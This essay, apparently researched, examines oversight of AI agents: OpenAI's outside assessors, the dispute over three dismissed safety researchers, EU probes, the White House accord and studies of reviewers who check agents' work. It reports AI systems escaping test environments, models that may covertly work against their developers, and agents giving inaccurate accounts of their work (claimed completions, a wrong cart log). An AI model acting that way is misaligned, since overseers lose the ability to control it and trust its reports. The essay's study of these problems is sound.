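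The access OpenAI describes is generous. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors will receive some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

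Assessors have less access than Altman's promise suggests. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons and chooses which staff Apollo may interview. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another AI safety group, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages.

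OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to accept them, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. This seems fair, except that OpenAI was under some pressure, including from its commitments under a voluntary White House accord. The assessors' findings can still be useful despite their limited access. If Apollo Research finds that OpenAI's monitoring misses a dangerous behaviour, it won't matter much who chose the interviewees. The limits matter more if Apollo finds nothing, because readers will then want to know what OpenAI withheld.

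#### Who controls what the public learns

A company has legitimate reasons to see a report before publication. The auditor may have made a mistake, or the report may describe a security flaw that attackers could exploit. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The public could receive a shortened version, while the company's board, executives and sometimes regulators receive the full one.

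In its principles, OpenAI also asks assessors to allow time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. That is reasonable for a security flaw if the delay has a deadline. Without one, a company could postpone an embarrassing report for as long as the problem remained.

Redactions need similar limits. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from an earlier pilot, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Outsiders can't tell whether such redactions protected trade secrets or hid bad news. A contract could at least let the auditor state how much the company removed, on what grounds, and whether the missing material would change the conclusions. It could also let the auditor show the full report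 to a regulator without asking the company first.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors often learn where to look from a company's staff. This is one reason a dispute about three dismissals at OpenAI matters for outside evaluation.

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's response to it. All three had pushed for more collaboration with outsiders on safety.

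The dismissals followed a leak investigation. On 1 September, the news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's security staff later asked the three to unlock their personal phones, according to Hindustan Times. Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood and had helped METR with the investigation. They found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the site.

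OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it didn't dismiss them for raising concerns. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in public. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it said the researchers had violated its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It also said that Signal wasn't an approved channel, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

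The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and call the stated reasons a pretext. They say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. But he wrote in a post, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that "talking to METR was my job".

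Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had asked the company to remove it, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not published what the three allegedly mishandled, and all the parties have reasons to present themselves well. The use of disappearing messages is also inconclusive, since they are a common security precaution, as Korbak points out, but make it impossible to check later what someone sent. Both sides would be better off if OpenAI had kept a record of what it allowed Korbak and Balesni to tell outsiders and through which channels.

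The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI was right. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups. If employees don't know what the three did wrong, it is safest for them to tell an evaluator nothing, even things they are allowed to say. Korbak has asked for clear rules on how staff may interact with auditors, which would also help OpenAI if it is worried about leaks. Anthropic, a rival developer, told its employees in October that they should share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. METR misses some important information under that rule, but employees can tell what they are allowed to share.

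Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that on 29 October twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and set a deadline of 13 November for answers.

Three days after that deadline, OpenAI announced agreements with outside assessors. These address one of the researchers' fears, that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR. They do less to help an employee who wants to speak to an assessor in confidence. NPR reports that if someone who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who thinks her managers are hiding a problem would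 therefore have to let the company know she wanted to talk about it.

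## Whether verifiability, verification and consequences follow in order

The route from a claim to a consequence seems to have four stages. A company makes a claim that others can check, a checker compares it with the evidence, a forum judges what the company did, and the company then corrects the problem or faces a penalty.

The lender's account freezes fit this model fairly well. The lender claims that an authorised employee approved every freeze beforehand, and it keeps records that would show whether this is true. An auditor finds 20 freezes with no earlier approval. A regulator decides that these broke the rules, then either orders the lender to reverse them or fines it.

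Novelli and colleagues list several ways that political theorists divide accountability into similar steps. Schedler's steps are information, justification and punishment. Mulgan's, in work later than his 2000 article, are information, discussion and rectification. Neither has a separate step for making claims checkable, but both give the actor a chance to reply, which the four-stage model leaves out. The lender might explain that a court had ordered the 20 freezes and that it had to carry them out at once. Under Bovens's definition, a regulator who verified the claim and fined the lender without asking for its explanation would not have held it to account. The judging stage should therefore include a hearing.

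Schedler and Mulgan also differ on the final stage of accountability. A fine punishes the lender but leaves the customer's account frozen. If the lender unfreezes the account and pays nothing, it has rectified the harm without being punished. Anyone designing a governance arrangement should decide whether it needs to punish, rectify or do both, because the power to do one doesn't always include the power to do the other.

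### Claims that nobody designed to be checkable

Someone can verify a claim only if it is verifiable, but nobody needs to have planned for the check. Suppose the lender never logged its reviewers' decisions. A reviewer might still have an email in which her manager told the team to approve everything before lunch. A forensic investigator might compare the times of the freezes with the building's door records and find that 200 freezes took effect after every reviewer had gone home.

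Regulators can make it easier for such evidence to reach them. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that AI companies had reported incidents to the Commission as the law requires, but that it had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Even an honest company can't report an incident it doesn't know about, and Virkkunen added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

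Unplanned evidence is much better at exposing false claims than at supporting true ones. One leaked email can refute a lender's claim that someone reviewed every freeze, but proving the claim takes a complete set of records. A dishonest lender may therefore get caught even if nobody planned to check its claims, but an honest lender has to plan ahead if it wants to prove its own.

### Claims that nobody checks

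A verifiable claim can go unchecked for years. Its verifiability is still useful, because a company that expects a check has a reason to behave well.

Suppose the lender could gain €1 million by skipping its reviews and falsely claiming that they took place. The fine for this is €10 million, and a check has an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If the regulator checks a share q of cases, a lender that cheats should expect to pay q × 0.8 × €10 million on average. Cheating doesn't pay if this is more than the gain:

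q × 0.8 × 10 million > 1 million, so q > 0.125.

The regulator therefore has to check more than 12.5 per cent of cases. At that rate she would catch only about one cheat in ten, but this is enough because the fine is ten times the gain.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Share of cases the regulator must check |
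|---|---|
| None | More than 12.5% |
| A lender that she catches must also repay the €1 million | More than 11.4% |
| Checks also wrongly condemn 10% of honest lenders, who pay the same fine | More than 14.3% |
| A check detects only 40% of cheating | More than 25% |
| The regulator fines only half of the cheats she catches | More than 25% |
| The fine is €1 million | Even checking every case is not enough |

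Wrongful findings raise the required share because they make honesty less worthwhile. The two rows that give 25 per cent matter most for the stage model because they show that a regulator who is reluctant to impose fines weakens deterrence as much as an auditor who misses half of the cheating she should find. The stages may follow in order once a case begins, but the lender considers all of them when it decides whether to cheat.

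The calculation treats the lender as a single decision-maker that knows the odds and cares only about its average gain. A manager who expects to change jobs before the next check has less reason to worry about it. The checks must also be hard to predict, or the lender could review its freezes properly only in the week of the inspection.

Deterrence also works only on people who know they are breaking a rule, or who could find out. If nobody at the lender realises that its agent treats women worse, the prospect of a fine won't make the lender stop, though it may give the lender a reason to check.

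### When a check leads back to an earlier stage

An auditor may discover that she can't reach a finding. Suppose she wants to check that reviewers opened each customer's repayment history, but the lender's software recorded only when they clicked "approve". She has shown that the claim was never checkable, not that it is false, and the lender has to change its software before anyone can try again. Even a successful check may need to be repeated after the agent is updated, because the finding may not hold for the new version.

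Two laws unrelated to AI require officials to keep reviewing their own ability to verify. Under section 2577 of the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the Secretary of State must report to Congress on how well the United States can verify each component of an arms control agreement it has concluded. Once the agreement is in force, the Secretary must also report any significant loss or change in the country's capacity to verify compliance. The reports must include spending on verification research and the number of full-time verification professionals. These figures matter because a country can lose the ability to verify a treaty by cutting its own staff, even if the other side hides nothing.

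The Secretary must assume that the other side could use every method of concealment the agreement doesn't expressly prohibit, and could change its standard practices to make checking harder. A regulator who took the same view of the lender would assume that the lender might keep a second set of logs unless a rule forbade it. That assumption is probably too suspicious for routine supervision, but making it is a sensible way to test a rule before adopting it.

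The other law concerned farm and countryside subsidies. Article 62 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1305/2013* (2013) required national authorities to assess, before a rural development programme began, whether its measures were "verifiable and controllable". They had to repeat the assessment while the programme ran, taking into account the results of past and current controls, and adjust any measure that failed it. For example, a country might pay farmers not to mow a meadow before July. If its inspectors came in September, they couldn't tell when the farmer had mowed. The authorities would have to send inspectors earlier or pay for something that lasts, such as a hedge.

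The EU has since replaced this regulation with one from 2021, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/130* (2023) sets some of the detailed rules for the new one. Both legal texts treat verifiability as something that can be lost and needs regular review, which suits AI systems better than a single assessment before release. The texts don't show how well officials carried out their duties.

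When an assessment fails, the American law requires a report, since the United States can't rewrite a treaty by itself. The European law required the authorities to change the measure, which they could do because they had written it. An AI regulator is often closer to the European authorities' position. If she finds that nobody can check whether a lender's staff "meaningfully reviewed" a freeze, she may be able to replace that requirement with one that an auditor can check.

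### From a finding to a consequence

A finding may have no consequences, even where the law requires them. The US government reports every year on whether other countries are complying with their arms control agreements. If it determines that a country isn't in full compliance, Section 2593e of Title 22 of the U.S. Code requires the Treasury to identify, within 30 days of the report, people and organisations from that country that contributed to the violation, along with anyone who gave them material support. The President must then stop federal agencies from buying goods or services from them.

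The President can delay the ban for up to 240 days in total while the other government deals with the problem, or waive it to protect intelligence sources. The law also excludes countries that cooperate closely with the United States on intelligence, whether or not they comply. Two countries could therefore break the same agreement in the same way, and only one country's companies would lose their contracts. Some of these exceptions are reasonable, since punishing a company could reveal how the government found out about the violation. But even a well-supported finding may not lead to a ban.

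A body without the power to punish can still bring about corrections. Meta launched its Oversight Board in 2019 to review its decisions about what people may post. The Board's rulings on particular posts bind Meta, but its broader recommendations don't. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that the Board has made more than 300 recommendations and that Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of them in whole or in part.

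That is a high rate for advice that Meta is free to ignore. But the figure is the Board's own count, and Yoshino and Lemos are members of the Board. "In part" could cover a very small change, and the Board may avoid recommending things it expects Meta to refuse. Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up similar bodies and to respond in public even to advice they reject. This is a useful minimum for any body that can't impose penalties, because a company that has to explain its refusal is at least answerable.

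Many governments have adopted parts of this sequence with little legal force behind them. Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited conduct and incident reporting in 20 jurisdictions without a leading AI developer. Eleven had at least one provision in each area, but only five had more than one in every area, and only 22 per cent of all provisions were in binding law. The prohibitions covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so authorities usually can't enforce them until someone has misused a system. Counting provisions is a crude measure, since one good law can do more than five weak ones. Still, a government could have provisions in every area and be unable to make a developer do anything.

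### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to National Law Review, the accord calls for four layers of controls and audits at each company.

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use.
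2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports of the internal team and the auditor, and ensures that the company deals with the problems they identify.

Together, these layers cover checking, judging and correcting, but the company runs almost all of it. It writes the standards, hires the auditor and has its own directors judge the results. The accord is voluntary and includes no penalties. It puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, sets no standards for auditors and doesn't require anyone to publish an audit.

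In the deterrence calculation, no amount of checking is enough if the penalty is zero. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which gives a company that breaks it little to fear. The company might still fear bad publicity, but it can avoid much of that by keeping a critical audit private. Existing law may help a little. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company would take a legal risk by falsely advertising a clean audit, though less of one by saying nothing.

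The strongest argument for the accord is that its audits would produce evidence others could use later. If an auditor warned a company in writing that its controls didn't work, someone harmed by its model might obtain that warning in a lawsuit. The accord also says it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time, which would be easier for Congress if companies already had them. Both arguments depend on companies carrying out real audits, and the accord can't force them to.

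On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies to agree on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

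These dates don't quite follow the order of the stages. The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for settling the standards, and the board committees may meet to review compliance before many standards are in place. Hiring an auditor early could help if the auditor warns the company that a proposed standard can't be checked, but the auditor would then be auditing against standards it had helped to write. All the deadlines were still in the future when the companies agreed to them, so the accord had not yet produced a public finding about any company.

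The task force is also an unlikely enforcer. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* identifies it as the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in superintelligence, so it may be reluctant to slow down an American company whose audit goes badly.

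### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The EU has the legal powers that the accord lacks. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight.

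| | White House accord | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding |
| Who checks | The company's internal team and an auditor that it hires | The provider and its outside experts; the AI Office can demand information and evaluate the model |
| Who judges | A committee of the company's board | The Commission |
| What may follow | Correction by the company | Restrictions on market access, or a fine |
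| Known use by December 2026 | A timetable | Requests for information |

Even the maximum fine may not deter a breach by itself. A company with annual sales of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. If the Commission checked every time, had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a breach and always imposed the maximum, the fine would still not deter a breach worth more than €480 million to the company. Restricting access to the European market could cost the company much more, so that threat may matter more than the fine if companies believe the Commission would carry it out.

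So far, the Commission has asked companies for information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after the office's powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports that companies whose models pose systemic risks received extra questions about their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act. According to Virkkunen, the Commission asked how companies use outside experts to test their most capable models and how they monitor those models after release.

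She told journalists in November that the AI Office was still analysing the replies. The Commission had also sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. It asked, for example, how many there had been and which had taken place in Europe. ECO dates these questions to the previous Friday, whereas Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says the Commission approached both companies about the incidents in October. The Commission may have sent more than one round of questions.

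Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. When Bloomberg published its report, the Commission had therefore neither confirmed an investigation nor imposed a fine.

The companies have admitted that the incidents happened, but the Commission still has to decide whether the companies broke the law. The AI Act exempts some research activities, and the agents escaped during testing. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could nevertheless count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A company can therefore confirm what a regulator suspected and still have a good chance of avoiding a penalty if the rules don't clearly cover what it did.

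The Commission's record under another law, the Digital Services Act, suggests that consequences may take a long time. The Commission has supervised large online platforms under that law since April 2023. According to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, it has reached preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases but has fined only AliExpress, Temu and X. Some of the other cases are still open, and it closed one against Facebook and Instagram in December after their owner, Meta, promised to make it easier to report illegal content, among other things. Meta paid no fine, but users of the two platforms should still benefit from that promise.

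Critics call the Commission too hesitant. It replies that its decisions must survive in court and that it wants better services rather than fines for their own sake. Both are good reasons for care, but some of its cases have run for years, while AI companies often replace their models within months. If an AI case took that long, the Commission could still fine the company, but an order to correct the model might come after the company had stopped using it.

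## Testing whether an answerable system is effectively overseen

Suppose a lender's loan-servicing agent freezes the wrong accounts every day, but the lender keeps complete logs, can name the employee who approved each freeze, replies to every complaint within a day and pays compensation for mistakes. The agent is fully answerable, and the lender could satisfy every regulator, court and customer who questions it. But oversight of the agent is effective only if someone prevents or corrects harmful freezes before they do damage.

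### How many harmful proposals get stopped

The lender's reviewer has 96 seconds for each of the 300 proposals she reviews a day. Suppose 20 of them are harmful, for instance because the agent misread a repayment history. She stops a harmful proposal only if four steps succeed. The probabilities below are illustrative, and each assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

| Step | Probability | Harmful proposals still on course to be stopped, out of 20 |
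|---|---|---|
| The proposal reaches her, instead of taking effect by a route that skips review | 0.9 | 18 |
| She recognises that it is harmful | 0.6 | 10.8 |
| She does so before approving it, and not when a similar case comes up an hour later | 0.5 | 5.4 |
| Her rejection actually prevents the freeze | 0.9 | 4.9 |

The chance that she stops a harmful proposal is therefore

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.243, or about 24 per cent.

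She stops about five of the 20, and the other 15 or so take effect. The next morning, the lender can explain each one, including what data the agent used, who approved the freeze and when.

The reviewer stops only 24 per cent of harmful proposals, which is lower than the success rate of any of the four steps, even though none of those rates looks disastrous. To stop 90 per cent, the steps would have to succeed more than 97 per cent of the time on average. The lender would gain more by improving the reviewer's ability to recognise problems in time than by sending her more proposals. She would stop about 49 per cent if she always recognised the problem in time, compared with 27 per cent if every proposal reached her.

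The steps also affect each other. If she takes longer over each case, she will probably recognise more of the harmful ones, but the queue will grow, and her manager may then exempt some cases from review. The numbers also depend on the harm. She can't see the agent's bias against women in any single proposal, so for that harm the second probability is close to zero, and so is the share she stops.

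### Volume and speed

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of how well people check an agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked for a large technology firm and had some experience with AI agents. They reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and leaves a trace, or record, of its plans, actions and screenshots.

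The third study was the most controlled. Each participant judged eight finished answers to questions that had required the agent to search the web, and half of the answers were wrong. Four answers came with the ordinary trace. The other four came with a new display that also listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, with links to the evidence. Participants had about five minutes for each answer.

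| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The detailed results imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display improved accuracy slightly, but only because participants rejected two fewer correct answers. It helped them find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but it also made them more confident when they missed one.

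With only 12 participants, the differences between the displays are uncertain. People missed nearly half of the errors with both displays, which is more worrying. They had good conditions, since they could search the web themselves and had only eight answers to check. Half of the answers were also wrong, which gave them a reason to stay alert, whereas only one proposal in 15 is harmful at the lender. The agent ran on GPT-5, a 2025 model, so the study is better evidence about human reviewers than about how often current agents make mistakes.

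At 221 seconds each, 300 proposals would take more than 18 hours to review. A loan proposal is probably quicker to check than an answer pieced together from several websites, so this figure is only a rough guide. But the lender should measure how long a proper review takes before deciding that 96 seconds is enough.

Reviewers may not even use the time they have. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that a shallow review is a rational response when checking takes much more effort than clicking "approve" and the consequences of a mistake feel remote. She cites five experiments in which people relied less on wrong AI outputs when checking became easier or mistakes had more serious consequences. If she is right, telling the lender's reviewer to be more careful will achieve little. Putting the repayment history on the same screen as the proposal would help more.

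Review capacity also doesn't grow just because an agent produces more. Jarmak cites a report that coding agents at the payments company Stripe propose more than 1,300 changes to its software each week, which people then review. That figure shows how quickly a queue can grow, although, as she points out, it doesn't measure how carefully anyone reads the changes.

Many small actions can also add up to a failure that no single action reveals. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. Each sale was trivial, but after a month the business had lost money.

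Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and oversight tools, including a second AI agent that acted as chief executive. Results improved substantially in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A company that relies on one agent to supervise another should therefore test the pair where it will use them.

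### Actions that are hard to undo

A reviewer who notices a mistake an hour late can still help if someone can undo it. The lender can lift a freeze the next morning, although the customer may have missed a rent payment. If the lender has also reported her to a credit agency, other companies may have turned her down before anyone corrects the report, so someone has to catch the mistake before the lender sends the report.

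Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs in advance. They also warn that undoing an action inside one system may not undo its effects elsewhere. For example, a programmer can restore files that an agent changed but can't recall a message that it sent. Trying the task again isn't a repair either, and it may send a second message.

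Outsiders can rarely find out how an agent's operator would stop or repair its actions. Shi and DiFranzo examined 46 research papers and 17 other public documents about AI agents, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. They recorded how clearly each described the agent's functions and the controls on it.

| What the document describes | Clearly | Partly |
|---|---|---|
| The tools the agent acts through | 40 | 15 |
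| Records of what the agent did | 37 | 23 |
| The limits of the agent's authority | 17 | 38 |
| When the agent hands a matter to someone else | 7 | 43 |
| A check before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| A check by someone or something independent of the agent | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair an action | 2 | 38 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

The audit has serious limits, which Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge. One person did the main coding, and nobody independently checked those judgements. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with enough detail to analyse, so the sample isn't representative. They also looked only at public information. The audit therefore can't show how many agents lack these controls, or whether existing controls work.

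The size of the gap also depends on whether partial descriptions are counted. Six documents clearly describe a check before a consequential action, and 37 clearly describe records. Including partial descriptions raises these numbers to 46 and 60. Researchers also have little reason to explain a complaints procedure in a paper. The other 17 sources showed a similar pattern, but 17 is a small number.

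The audit is still a useful warning to anyone buying an agent. A lender that reads the seller's documentation will probably learn what the agent can do and what it records, but may have to ask how to stop a freeze and who can reverse one.

An undo mechanism is also useless if the agent can destroy it. Jarmak mentions an incident in which a database and the data needed to recover it were exposed to the same failure. The lender should therefore store each account's earlier status where the agent can't change it.

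### Summaries that mislead

A reviewer with 96 seconds will often read only the agent's summary. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the same system may then take an action, explain it and vouch for the result. If the agent has misread a repayment history, its summary will probably repeat the mistake.

Something similar happened in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which participants worked with the agent while it ran. One participant, who was ordering food, believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the shopping cart, but the cart contained only two.

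In another task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The agent's most common mistake, in six attempts, was to estimate the price of a child's ticket when it couldn't find it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none arrived at the right answer.

In the second study, participants reviewed finished tasks with three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of what the answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognised wrong answers as wrong 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the text and 65 per cent with the checklist. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so part of the difference may be due to task difficulty. The checklist also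 took the longest, at almost nine minutes per answer.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. This mistake is easy to make because a sensible plan can go wrong in a single step. At the lender, the summary "checked the repayment history, found two missed payments, proposed a freeze" looks equally sensible whether or not the customer missed those payments.

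An agent's report that it has finished is also weak evidence that it succeeded. In one set of tests that Jarmak reports, a model submitted work in every trial but solved only 44 per cent of the tasks, according to an external check. The reviewer's screen should therefore show the payment record directly from the lender's account system, next to the agent's summary of it.

### Responsibility without authority

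The reviewer's name appears on most of the 15 harmful freezes that take effect each day, so the lender could easily blame her. She would then be what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking blame that would otherwise fall on the technology and the organisation behind it.

Elish developed the idea from accidents long before today's AI agents. One was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators misunderstood what was happening, partly because a light on the control panel went out when the system sent a signal to close a valve, whether or not the valve had closed. Another was the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected mid-flight, and the pilots suddenly had to take over in conditions they had rarely practised.

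In such cases, the people made real mistakes, but in situations that others had designed. The lender's reviewer may be in a similar position if her screen hides the evidence or she has too little time to read it.

She may also lack the power to act on what she sees. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, where the system can still carry out an action the reviewer has rejected, from an effective gate, where her rejection controls what the system can do next. Both may produce the same log entry, "rejected by reviewer 12", so an investigator would have to check the account system to find out whether the freeze went ahead.

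The idea of a moral crumple zone shouldn't excuse every reviewer, though. A reviewer who has good evidence, enough time and a working "reject" button but approves everything without looking deserves some of the blame. The lender can't fairly decide whether its reviewer deserves blame until it knows what she was able to see and stop.

### Justifications the overseer cannot assess

A reviewer may have plenty of time and authority but still be unable to judge the agent's reasons. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes two versions of this problem. The first is opacity, where the reasoning is hidden. For example, some American judges use a program called COMPAS that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, but its developer has treated its workings as a trade secret. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use it in sentencing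 as long as they received warnings about its limitations, but the warnings didn't give them a way to check the score.

The second version is incomprehensibility, where people can see all of the reasoning but can't follow it. Disclosure could solve the first problem but not this one. AI developers also report that their models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

#### Whether a large capability gap undermines accountability too

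When oversight fails, the lender can still explain its decisions afterwards. Rost argues that this kind of accountability couldn't substitute for oversight if an AI system were far more capable than the people overseeing it. The argument has four steps.

1. Accountability has three parts: people can see what an institution does, it has to justify its conduct, and they can impose consequences.
2. In existing institutions, a strength in one part can make up for a weakness in another.
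3. Each part depends on the overseers' ability to judge the institution's performance for themselves.
4. If the system far exceeds them in every relevant field, they lose this ability, so all three parts weaken together.

Rost's main contrast is with central banks. A central bank may say little about its reasoning, but its leaders have to testify before legislators, who have economists to help them understand the answers. Politicians can also replace those leaders through the appointments process. If a far more capable AI system testified, legislators might not understand its answers or know when it deserved a sanction.

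The contrast is useful, but it doesn't quite support Rost's conclusion. Legislators can judge a central bank partly because someone else measures inflation, and they can look up that number without understanding the bank's models. A capability gap may therefore matter less where people can measure the outcome independently, just as someone who barely knows the rules of chess can still tell which program wins more games.

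Rost replies that overseers might see an outcome without being able to tell whether the system caused it, and that the system might foresee how people would judge it and influence the measurements. The first problem already exists for central banks, since inflation also depends on things like energy prices, but it would be worse for a system working on many complicated problems at once. The second is a good reason to have someone else collect the data, using methods the system can't influence.

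Rost is also writing about a hypothetical AI system that itself holds public authority. The lender's agent has no such authority, and a court can make its operator pay without understanding how the agent works. For systems like the lender's agent, a large capability gap would weaken explanations more than it would weaken liability.

The lender could face a small version of this problem today. The agent might propose freezing an account with no missed payments because it predicts that the customer will soon stop paying. The reviewer can't tell from the account whether the prediction is right. If the lender freezes every such account, it won't find out later either, because the freeze itself may cause the customer to miss payments. The lender could test the agent's predictions without following its reasoning by leaving a random selection of these accounts open and counting how many of those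 customers stop paying.

### Comparing the remedies

Hiring more reviewers would allow more time for each proposal and may be worth the money, but extra time alone didn't stop participants in the trace studies from missing errors. At 221 seconds per proposal, the lender would need three reviewers instead of one, and the cost would rise with every proposal the agent makes.

#### Limits set in advance

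Another option is to stop the agent from taking certain actions at all. Baum and colleagues' account of responsibility also depends on what a person sets up beforehand. They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided supervising an automated system into planning its task, instructing it, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long because people's attention drifts, so it makes sense to put more effort into the work before and after the agent runs.

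For example, the lender could block all freezes on accounts with no missed payments. It should build this limit into the account system, because an agent may ignore or misunderstand a rule in its instructions. As Jarmak notes, warning an agent not to do something doesn't remove its ability to do it.

A limit like this works at any speed and doesn't need anyone to be watching. But it covers only harms someone foresaw, and it may block useful actions. The lender, for instance, might have good reason to freeze an account with no missed payments if a criminal had taken it over. The hand-over rules in Baum and colleagues' agenda would help here, for example by sending a case to a person whenever the agent is too uncertain.

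#### Fire alarms and police patrols

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways for the US Congress to oversee government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress checks a sample of an agency's work for problems on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to notice problems and complain, then responds when they do.

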